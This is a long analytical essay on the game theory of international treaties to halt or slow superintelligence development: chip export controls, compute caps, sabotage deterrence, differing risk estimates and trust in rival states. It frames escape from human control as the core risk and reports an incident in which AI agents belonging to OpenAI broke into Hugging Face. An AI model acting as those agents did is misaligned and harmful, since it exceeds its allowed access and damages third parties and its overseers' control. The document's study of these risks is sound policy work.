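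The Montreal Protocol included a minimum-participation clause. Under Article 16 of the text published by the UN Environment Programme, it would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later to ban imports of products containing them. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. A non-party could avoid the import bans by proving that it obeyed the same limits.

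An example shows how the two clauses work together. Suppose ten countries trade with one another, and joining a treaty costs each of them 2. Members refuse to trade with non-members, and each lost trading partner costs a country 1. If five others have joined, a sixth would pay 2 and lose four partners, for a total of 6, while staying out would cost it 5. If six others have joined, joining costs 5 and staying out costs 6. Once seven countries belong, none of them wants to leave and the other three want to join. A clause that delays the treaty until seven have ratified lets early signers join without risk.

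*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports a laboratory test of such links between trade and a public good. Players tried the link more often when any one of them could impose it on the whole group, but they coordinated less reliably. Groups did better overall when the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, although they tried it less often.

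In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) notes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. Countries believed the threat because the restrictions would also help those imposing them, by stopping production from moving to non-parties. Rich countries also paid poor ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. By contrast, under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period. It could avoid this penalty by insisting on a generous new target or by missing that one as well.

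Protecting the ozone layer was also easier than most global problems. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasonable substitutes for CFCs, strong scientific agreement, and benefits large enough to justify some influential states acting alone. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, and scientists disagree about the danger. But members of an AI treaty could threaten not to sell advanced chips to non-members, as the Montreal Protocol restricted CFC trade with countries outside it. Carrying out the threat would cost sellers money, but it would also stop dangerous projects from moving abroad, so sellers who feared those projects would have reason to do it.

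### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would begin with the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible. The two would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which other states with power over AI development could join later. Countries that signed would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States and China could impose economic sanctions on countries that hesitated to sign.

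The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict enough that the ban would cover a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they would let the parties change it.

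To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to monitored chips to check whether people were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each power would assume the other was hiding chips.

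The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or verification harder. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, informants and ordinary intelligence work. Developers could still build specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars.

Restricting research matters because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one at today's legal maximum. Sixteen H100s would now need two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four more years of such progress, they could achieve the same result in one to three weeks. If the research ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, runs that need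 no approval would not catch up for about eleven years. But a single breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of computing progress at once.

Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. If one of them, or a member that cheated, still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving control problems and agreed that their methods worked.

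Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They also acknowledge that leaving chips in place would let a country that openly broke the treaty move fast. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could delay such a country by a decade or more, but people would lose today's AI applications. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

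### Hold-outs that doubt the danger

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* makes the weakest-link argument in its purest form, claiming that no informed state would cheat. But by the earlier formula, a government that put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent would build the AI unless it thought extinction was at least 19 times as bad as winning was good.

According to the page, the major powers could make building superintelligence irrational even for a sceptical state by announcing that they would regard any attempt as a threat to their lives and would use force if necessary. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

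Suppose a sceptical government sees a 5 per cent risk of extinction and, like the government that hoped to double its country's output, thinks extinction would be 4.4 times as bad as winning would be good. Building alone then has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.4, or 0.73 times the value of winning. If being stopped would be as bad as winning would be good, the government would hold back once it saw more than a 42 per cent chance that the coalition would stop it, even if it still put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent.

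The government would still have to believe the threat. Unlike most punishments for free-riding, destroying the project would directly protect the countries that did it, so they would have reason to act. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, made a similar argument in TIME in 2024. It proposed a treaty to halt unsafe training when AI came too close to escaping control, and argued that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would want to prevent uncontrollable AI elsewhere. But attacking a nuclear power could be as disastrous as letting the project continue. A coalition that saw a 50 per cent chance of extinction might rationally accept a 20 per cent chance of an equally ruinous war, but one that put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would not. The threat is therefore less credible against the states most able to build superintelligence than against weak states.

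### Restraint by threat of sabotage

States could also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a superpower would disable a rival's project rather than let it produce superintelligence. The rival might lose control of its AI, which could kill everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

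*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how states could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It mentions the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents show that states have sabotaged dangerous projects, but sabotage did not stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

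MAIM does not require governments to believe that AI could escape human control. A government that feared only a rival's victory would still have a reason to sabotage the rival's AI projects, and one that wanted to race would have a reason to stop if it expected sabotage. This works only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them in time. A rational victim must also prefer losing the work to starting a war. That preference is more plausible after a cyberattack on one training run than after a missile strike on the victim's largest data centres.

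Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this balance could become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain. The balance would also be harder to maintain if AI projects needed less computing power. Two superpowers can watch and threaten a few enormous data centres, but they may not be able to find a project that fits in an ordinary building. More countries could also afford such a project, including some that neither superpower was watching.

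### Plan A: slow down together

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a joint slowdown in detail. In its scenario, called Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI advances rapidly under joint regulation in the early 2030s, then stops at the level of human geniuses in the middle of the decade while researchers work on control.

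Plan A assumes that each government would cheat if it could profit from it. The United States and China would each regulate their own companies and check on the other's. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the computing power its rival had built since signing, either with remote kill switches or by attacking data centres placed in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. A government that walked out would therefore lose much of what it had gained under the deal. Both countries would also keep benefiting from better AI for most of the period, which should make them less eager to leave than under a complete halt.

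Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, explains that the agreement would begin with the two powers and later include other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central to the problem. He also points out that the project's own assessment lists essential verification systems that do not exist yet, although the scenario has them working worldwide in about three years.

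Plan A aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using the rest would fall behind the open ones. That is reassuring if the main fear is that a cheater will win the race. But Scher and colleagues judge hidden chips by their absolute number, because a project far behind the leaders could still be large enough to produce an AI that nobody can control. Plan A would protect against such an AI only if the open projects' more advanced systems are themselves under control and can contain whatever the secret project builds.

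The two proposals also differ on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict it, whereas Plan A would make it transparent so that each side could see what the other was doing. This openness would also let a secret project copy every new idea. To limit such copying, Plan A would steer developers towards improvements that need enormous computing power and away from ideas that anyone could use on a few chips.

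The plan assumes that hidden computing power will take about ten years to become a practical route to superintelligence. If computing needs kept falling by a factor of three each year, a training run that now takes 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²² after ten years. That is barely above the level at which the treaty of Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training.

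## What if the danger is uncertain or disputed?

Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but a rational state can still make a decision by averaging its estimates. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 20 per cent, it acts as though the risk were 12.5 per cent. Disagreement between states is a harder problem. In their RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. If one government is much less worried than the other, racing may be rational given its beliefs, and the other may then race too.

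### A worried state and a sceptical one

Suppose two states both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. By the earlier formula, each would break a ban if it put the risk of doom below 10 per cent. One state puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. The table shows their expected payoffs, assuming that winning is worth 1, a rival's victory −1 and doom −9, and that two racing states are equally likely to win.

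| A state's expected payoff | State that sees a 5% risk | State that sees a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

The sceptical state does better by racing, whether or not its rival does. The worried state would keep the ban if its rival did, but it expects the sceptical state to race, and it would rather have an even chance of winning than none. So both race, even though neither has reasoned badly and the worried state thinks the race has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

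Even the sceptical state would prefer a ban to a mutual race, so the threat of retaliation can deter it from breaking one. Under the earlier formula for a ban with retaliation, it would comply if it had less than a 47 per cent chance of finishing before its rival responded. However, it loses only 0.45 from a mutual race, compared with 1.8 for the worried state, so it can hold out for better terms.

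A sceptical state would also find it easier to accept a pause that leads to safe superintelligence than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues leave differences in states' beliefs to later research, but one can easily vary the risk in their model while holding fixed a racing state's advantage over an equally capable state that pauses. If the winner takes everything and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state gains by breaking the pause only if it estimates the risk at below about 4 per cent. A state that estimates the risk at 5 per cent would break a permanent ban but keep this pause.

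Two worried states can also end up racing if neither knows what the other believes. With the payoffs in the table, a state that sees a 20 per cent risk should keep the ban only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to keep it too. If each thinks the other is probably a sceptic, both race, even though they agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each government knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

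### How far apart are the estimates?

Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, published in 2025. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. Researchers are therefore divided fairly evenly over whether the risk reaches 10 per cent, the threshold that separates the two states in the example. Median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5 per cent, while an older survey found an average estimate of 31 per cent for a bad or extremely bad outcome.

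The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". But in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a record of accurate predictions gave a median of about 0.4 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent.

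A state that accepted Amodei's figure as the risk of doom would keep a ban if doom was more than three times as bad as winning was good. One that accepted the forecasters' figure would keep it only if doom was more than about 250 times as bad. But the two figures measure different risks. Amodei's is the risk of things going really badly, which could happen without everyone dying, and the forecasters' figure includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century. A government deciding whether to build it needs to know the risk if it does, which must be higher than 0.4 per cent if the forecasters thought superintelligence might not be built this century.

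### When is a low estimate irrational?

Two careful governments could read the same research and still reach different estimates of the danger, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. An estimate of 5 per cent is therefore not irrational just because other people's are higher. It becomes irrational if the government ignores evidence it has, or does not revise its estimate when new evidence should change it.

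Probability theory gives a rule for how much an event should change an estimate. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. After an event, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the event was if the claim is true than if it is false. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such a break-in was twice as likely in a world where superintelligence would escape control as in one where it would not, the worried government should raise its estimate from 20 to 33 per cent. The sceptical one should go from 5 to 9.5 per cent, which is still just too low for it to keep the ban. If the break-in was instead three times as likely, the estimates should rise to 43 and 14 per cent, and each government would keep the ban if the other did.

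In both cases the governments learn from the same event, but their estimates end up further apart in percentage points than they began. A treaty depends on whether both estimates end up on the same side of the line. A government that began with the forecasters' 0.4 per cent would cross it only after seeing evidence about 28 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the other.

People can reasonably disagree about how much the break-in should count. A sceptic who had expected AI agents to cause security breaches on the way to safe superintelligence has little reason to change his mind, while one who had said that AI systems would never do such a thing has strong reason to. A government that treats every year without an incident as a sign that AI is safe also has to treat an incident as a sign of danger.

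A public incident can also help states coordinate. Both governments see it, and each knows that the other has seen it, which is not true of a secret warning from one government's own scientists. But each may still doubt that the other drew the same conclusion.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll the same year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But a single poll cannot show that concern has grown. The choice between racing and pausing also depends on how valuable people think winning the race is, and that can rise along with their fear of AI.

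### If nobody knows where the danger begins

States might agree that some level of AI capability would be fatal without knowing what that level is. Climate negotiators face a similar problem, because warming past some unknown point could cause abrupt and irreversible damage. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) compares a known threshold with an unknown one.

In the model, a catastrophe follows if countries together cut their emissions by less than a certain amount. If countries know that amount and all but one do their share, the one that falls short brings the catastrophe on itself as well as everyone else. No country wants to do that if the catastrophe is bad enough. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem like the stag hunt, and a treaty only has to set each country's share.

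The catastrophe may have to be very bad before self-interest leads countries to avoid it. In one of Barrett's examples, with 20 countries, avoiding it is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50 units. But a country will do its share out of self-interest only if it would lose at least 420.5. Between the two figures, the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and with these numbers no treaty can get them out of it.

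Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference, because countries can base their decisions on the expected damage. Uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it is much more harmful. If countries don't know where the threshold is, one that does slightly less than its share makes catastrophe only slightly more likely rather than certain, and what it saves may be worth the added risk. Every country can reason this way, so cooperation breaks down.

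The argument applies to AI, with the important difference that one state might cross the fatal level of capability alone. A state that built superintelligence would face the whole risk, wherever that level was. Uncertainty does the most harm if a small step past the agreed limit would bring a large advantage.

Suppose the fatal level is equally likely to be any of the next 100 steps in capability, and extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good. Taking the first step adds a 1 per cent chance of extinction, an expected loss of 0.09 times the value of winning. If a one-step lead is worth a tenth of winning, a state takes the step. Its rival catches up, and there is again reason to take the next one. By the time the risk from the next step is high enough to stop them, they have taken nine steps and run a 9 per cent chance of killing everyone, and neither is ahead. If they had known that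 the fatal level was one of the next ten steps, the first step would have added a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and neither would have taken it.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues turned the problem into a game in 2008. Students played in groups of six. Each student received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

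| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected payoff if everyone gives €20 | Expected payoff if nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, giving nothing was the sensible choice, so the groups that faced that risk are not evidence of irrationality. They resemble states that think the danger from AI is small. Surprisingly, half of the groups that faced a 90 per cent risk also failed.

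Barrett blames this mainly on the rules, which did not let players talk to one another. If they could have signed a treaty and given any amount, nobody would have wanted to leave it. If one player left, the other five could cut their total contribution to €84, knowing that the sixth would do best to pay the missing €36. That player would end up with €4 instead of €20.

Groups sometimes do much better even without a treaty. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018), 324 members of the public played the game at a 90 per cent risk at a fair in Barcelona. Every group reached the target, whether its members began with equal or unequal sums. In the unequal groups, players who began with €20 gave 71 per cent of their money, while those who began with €60 gave 47 per cent. The players knew that their contributions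 would pay for tree planting if they succeeded, which may have made them more generous.

Inequality was more harmful in other experiments. Vicens and colleagues describe one by Tavoni and colleagues in which unequal groups failed more often, but did better when players could announce how much they planned to give. In another, by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, players cooperated less when the rich faced a lower risk than the poor. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a race between a worried state and a sceptical one, but its players faced different levels of danger, while the two states would disagree about a danger they share.

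Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the theory about thresholds on 500 German students in groups of ten. In an experiment two years earlier, they had found that players coped well with uncertainty about the size of a loss but not about the threshold. This time they varied how uncertain the threshold was. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

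| Number of chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The theory predicts a change of this kind. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Suppose the group is about to buy 155 chips and the threshold is somewhere between 145 and 155. A student who holds back one chip adds about a 10 per cent chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so buying the chip is better. If the range is 140 to 160 and the group is about to buy 160, holding back a chip adds only about a 5 per cent chance, or €0.75, so holding back is better. Holding back becomes the better choice once the range is wider than 15.8 chips. Students facing wider ranges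 still gave more than pure self-interest would predict, but not enough to be safe.

### Would a warning come in time?

Real governments might start out very uncertain and learn more as they approach the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in Australia. They used Milinski's game, with dollars and a 90 per cent loss for failure. Players could make proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Some groups knew the target was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

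| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Target of $120 | 9 of 10 |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Between $84 and $156 after a warning | 4 of 10 |
| Between $108 and $132 after a warning | 7 of 10 |

The vaguer warning had little effect. Groups gave much more in the second half of the game after the more precise warning, but there were so few groups that the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player just $22.

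The break-in at Hugging Face was more like the vague warning. It showed that AI agents could attack another company's systems, but not how much more capable they would have to become before people could no longer stop them. Research that located that point more precisely might help a treaty more than another frightening incident would. Until that research is done, a treaty would have to set its own limit, as Scher and colleagues propose for training runs, and enforce it through inspections and penalties.

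### Can students stand in for states?

Most of the evidence comes from students playing for small sums. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies of climate games. Ninety-two used only students, while 21 included people closer to the problem, such as climate policymakers or members of affected communities. Only 17 let players communicate. Martin and colleagues still think threshold games fit treaty negotiations well, and better than they fit everyday choices about travel or food.

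Unlike the students in these games, governments can negotiate for years, hire experts, inspect one another and punish cheating. They also face pressures that the games leave out, such as having to win elections and fearing that a rival will exploit their cooperation to conquer them. The organisers gave the students odds they had every reason to believe, but no one can state the odds for superintelligence with the same authority.

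The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often states would succeed. They are better evidence of how knowledge of the threshold affects success, since the same kind of people did well or badly depending on what they knew about it. Governments would also face the incentive that made students hold back a chip.

### Is it safer to know how strong a rival is?

States in a race may also be unsure of each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that two bitter enemies take more risks when each can see how capable the other is, but in their model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the state that is behind can still win.

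Learning how capable a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states that discover a wide gap have less reason to cut corners, because the leader's position is fairly secure and the laggard would gain little. Two that discover they are close may both cut their precautions to get ahead. The second effect is stronger when small leads usually decide the race. In one example, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, openness is more dangerous than secrecy if a lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning, and safer if the chance is lower.

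Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had them. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were narrowly behind and sped up their own programme. The space race is weak evidence about danger, though, because a hurried satellite launch did not threaten the whole world.

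If the loser's AI could escape control as well as the winner's, a state gains less from being careful, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the model's formula implies that two bitter enemies who know neither side's capability each take half as many precautions as they would if only the winner's mattered.

While the United States and China keep a pause, each needs to know quickly if the other is cheating. But if the pause has failed and they are nearly level, knowing exactly how far the other has progressed could make them race more recklessly. The hardware that Aarne and Petrie propose would suit both situations better than open access to laboratories, because it need not reveal how capable an AI is.

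## What if each side doubts that the other is rational?

In a stag hunt, a state that would prefer to keep a pause still races if it expects its rival to race. The rival might race because it thinks the danger is small, but its leaders might also misunderstand the situation, give in to pressure at home or want to win whatever the consequences. Two rational governments that both fear losing control of AI can therefore race to disaster because each suspects the other is irrational.

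### How much trust does a pause require?

Suppose a state thinks its rival will pause with probability q. Pausing then has an expected value of qR + (1 − q)S, and racing has an expected value of qT + (1 − q)P. Pausing is better if:

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here P − S is what the state loses by pausing if its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing if its rival pauses. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals with a catastrophe cost of 4 have payoffs of 0.50 (R), 0.20 (T), −0.18 (P) and −0.31 (S). Before rounding, these give a threshold of about 31 per cent. The threshold rises quickly as the catastrophe cost falls:

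| Catastrophe cost | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 1.6 | 100% |

A government that fears catastrophe less needs more trust in its rival before it will pause, because it loses less by racing while the rival pauses and risks more by pausing alone.

A state that believes its rival is rational can still race if it doubts that the rival trusts it. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is rational, but sees only a 30 per cent chance that a rational B would trust A enough to pause. A then puts the chance that B pauses at 27 per cent, so at a catastrophe cost of 4 it races. If B reasons the same way, both race. Talking about the problem can make it worse. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that a hunter who voices his suspicions leads the others to expect him to leave the hunt, which gives them a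 reason to leave first.

### Why rational rivals stop when they can see each other

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what prevents such a pause.

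Unlike their earlier model, in which firms could keep pace with safety research, this one has no safety research, and firms can end the danger only by stopping. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. As before, each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, and a disaster ends both. While either firm is still advancing, both face a risk of disaster that depends on how advanced the leader is. If both stop before a disaster, they keep earning from the technology they have.

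Suppose a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress reduces that growth by 0.25, and the hazard rises over time. A firm whose rival has already stopped will continue until the hazard reaches 0.5, because until then the growth outweighs the risk. If both firms are still racing at that point and one stops, the other will see that it is racing alone and stop at once. The first firm can therefore predict that stopping will end the race, which it prefers to going further, so neither firm goes past that point. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will follow in turn.

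The firms still stop later than they would like. When both advance, their profits grow at only 0.25, so they would stop when the hazard reached 0.25 if they could bind themselves to do so. Because they compete, they continue until it reaches 0.5.

The argument also assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, threats to do so could keep a race going beyond the stopping point, but could also help the firms stop earlier. A state that dismantled its data centres would fit the model better than one that only switched them off.

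### If the news arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a random delay. In their example, the hazard is constant at 1, firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1, and the growth rates are as before. The hazard is high enough that both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other's decisions without delay. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74, because the firm falls behind and still faces the danger.

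If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria, and racing forever makes disaster certain. If the delay is shorter, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time. The firms may still go too far, since each would rather stop second and gain a little ground before it learns that the other has stopped, but they hold out for less time when the delay is shorter.

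Fifteen units is a very long delay in this example, because a race at that hazard lasts one unit on average before disaster. A firm would stop first even if the news had only about a 6 per cent chance of arriving in time. Firms that are certain of each other's rationality therefore need very little transparency.

### A rival that might never stop

Much more changes if each firm doubts that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh borrow a device from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who in 1982 studied how a small chance of facing an irrational opponent affects rational players. Each firm may now be a "crazy" type that never stops. A sane government would behave the same way if it were convinced that superintelligence was harmless.

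Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational. If news takes two units of time to arrive on average, the formulas give three zones:

| Trust | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | They may both stop at once, and the chance that they race until disaster has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises |

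The upper limit is 24 per cent when trust is 30 per cent and about 4 per cent when trust is 50 per cent. In the lowest zone, two rational firms destroy themselves in every equilibrium, purely because neither can tell that the other is rational.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. As in the stag hunt, the firms need more trust when the danger is smaller. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that the firms would always race unless trust was above about 38 per cent.

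These are again firms with only their profits to lose. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would stop with less trust in its rival, because it would gain more if the rival turned out to be rational.

### How better monitoring can make things worse

As news arrives faster in this model, early stopping can become impossible and then possible again. Suppose each firm sees only a 1-in-11 chance that its rival is rational. The table shows what each course of action is worth to a firm.

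| Average delay before news arrives | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Race until news arrives that the rival has stopped | Stop first, so that a rational rival follows | Race forever, as does the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1.58 | 1.44 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 1 unit | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 units | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

When news that a firm has stopped takes four units of time to arrive, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date. When the news takes one unit, each firm would rather keep racing until it knows that the other has stopped. But if both wait for proof, neither ever stops. Neither will stop first, because stopping first is worth less to it than racing forever, so both race until disaster.

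When news takes only half a unit to arrive, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will probably hear in time to follow. With this level of trust, the harmful range of delays runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 units. Even at half a unit, which is below that range, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race until disaster is still 73 per cent.

If two states deeply distrust each other, their agreement to stop on the same day could therefore fail because their intelligence about each other had improved from poor to mediocre. They would need either much faster detection or more trust.

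### The security dilemma

An arms race also makes trust harder to build. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any country's coast and cut off its trade. In 2024 a US government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Even if its only purpose were to prevent Chinese domination, Chinese officials would have good reason to see it as an attempt at American domination.

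In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AI makes such fears harder to settle. Officials can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

In Jervis's account, the strongest cause of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it cooperated and its rival cheated. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could safely let the Soviet Union take a small lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but otherwise it has to act on its worst suspicions. Anyone who believes that a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive is treating their own country as one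 that could not survive being cheated.

Fear can also narrow the choices that officials consider. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and recommended building. He never mentioned the case in which neither did. People who argue for racing to superintelligence by asking only who will build it first also leave out the possibility that neither side builds it.

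### How a state can show that it is trustworthy

Promises do little to build trust. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that trustworthy states can instead reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. This works provided that trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd developed the theory in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

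*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out his model with simple numbers. Two states meet twice, and neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a rival that cooperates. For an untrustworthy state, exploitation is worth 2 and mutual cooperation 1. Both types get 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if they are exploited. In the first meeting, these payoffs are multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake.

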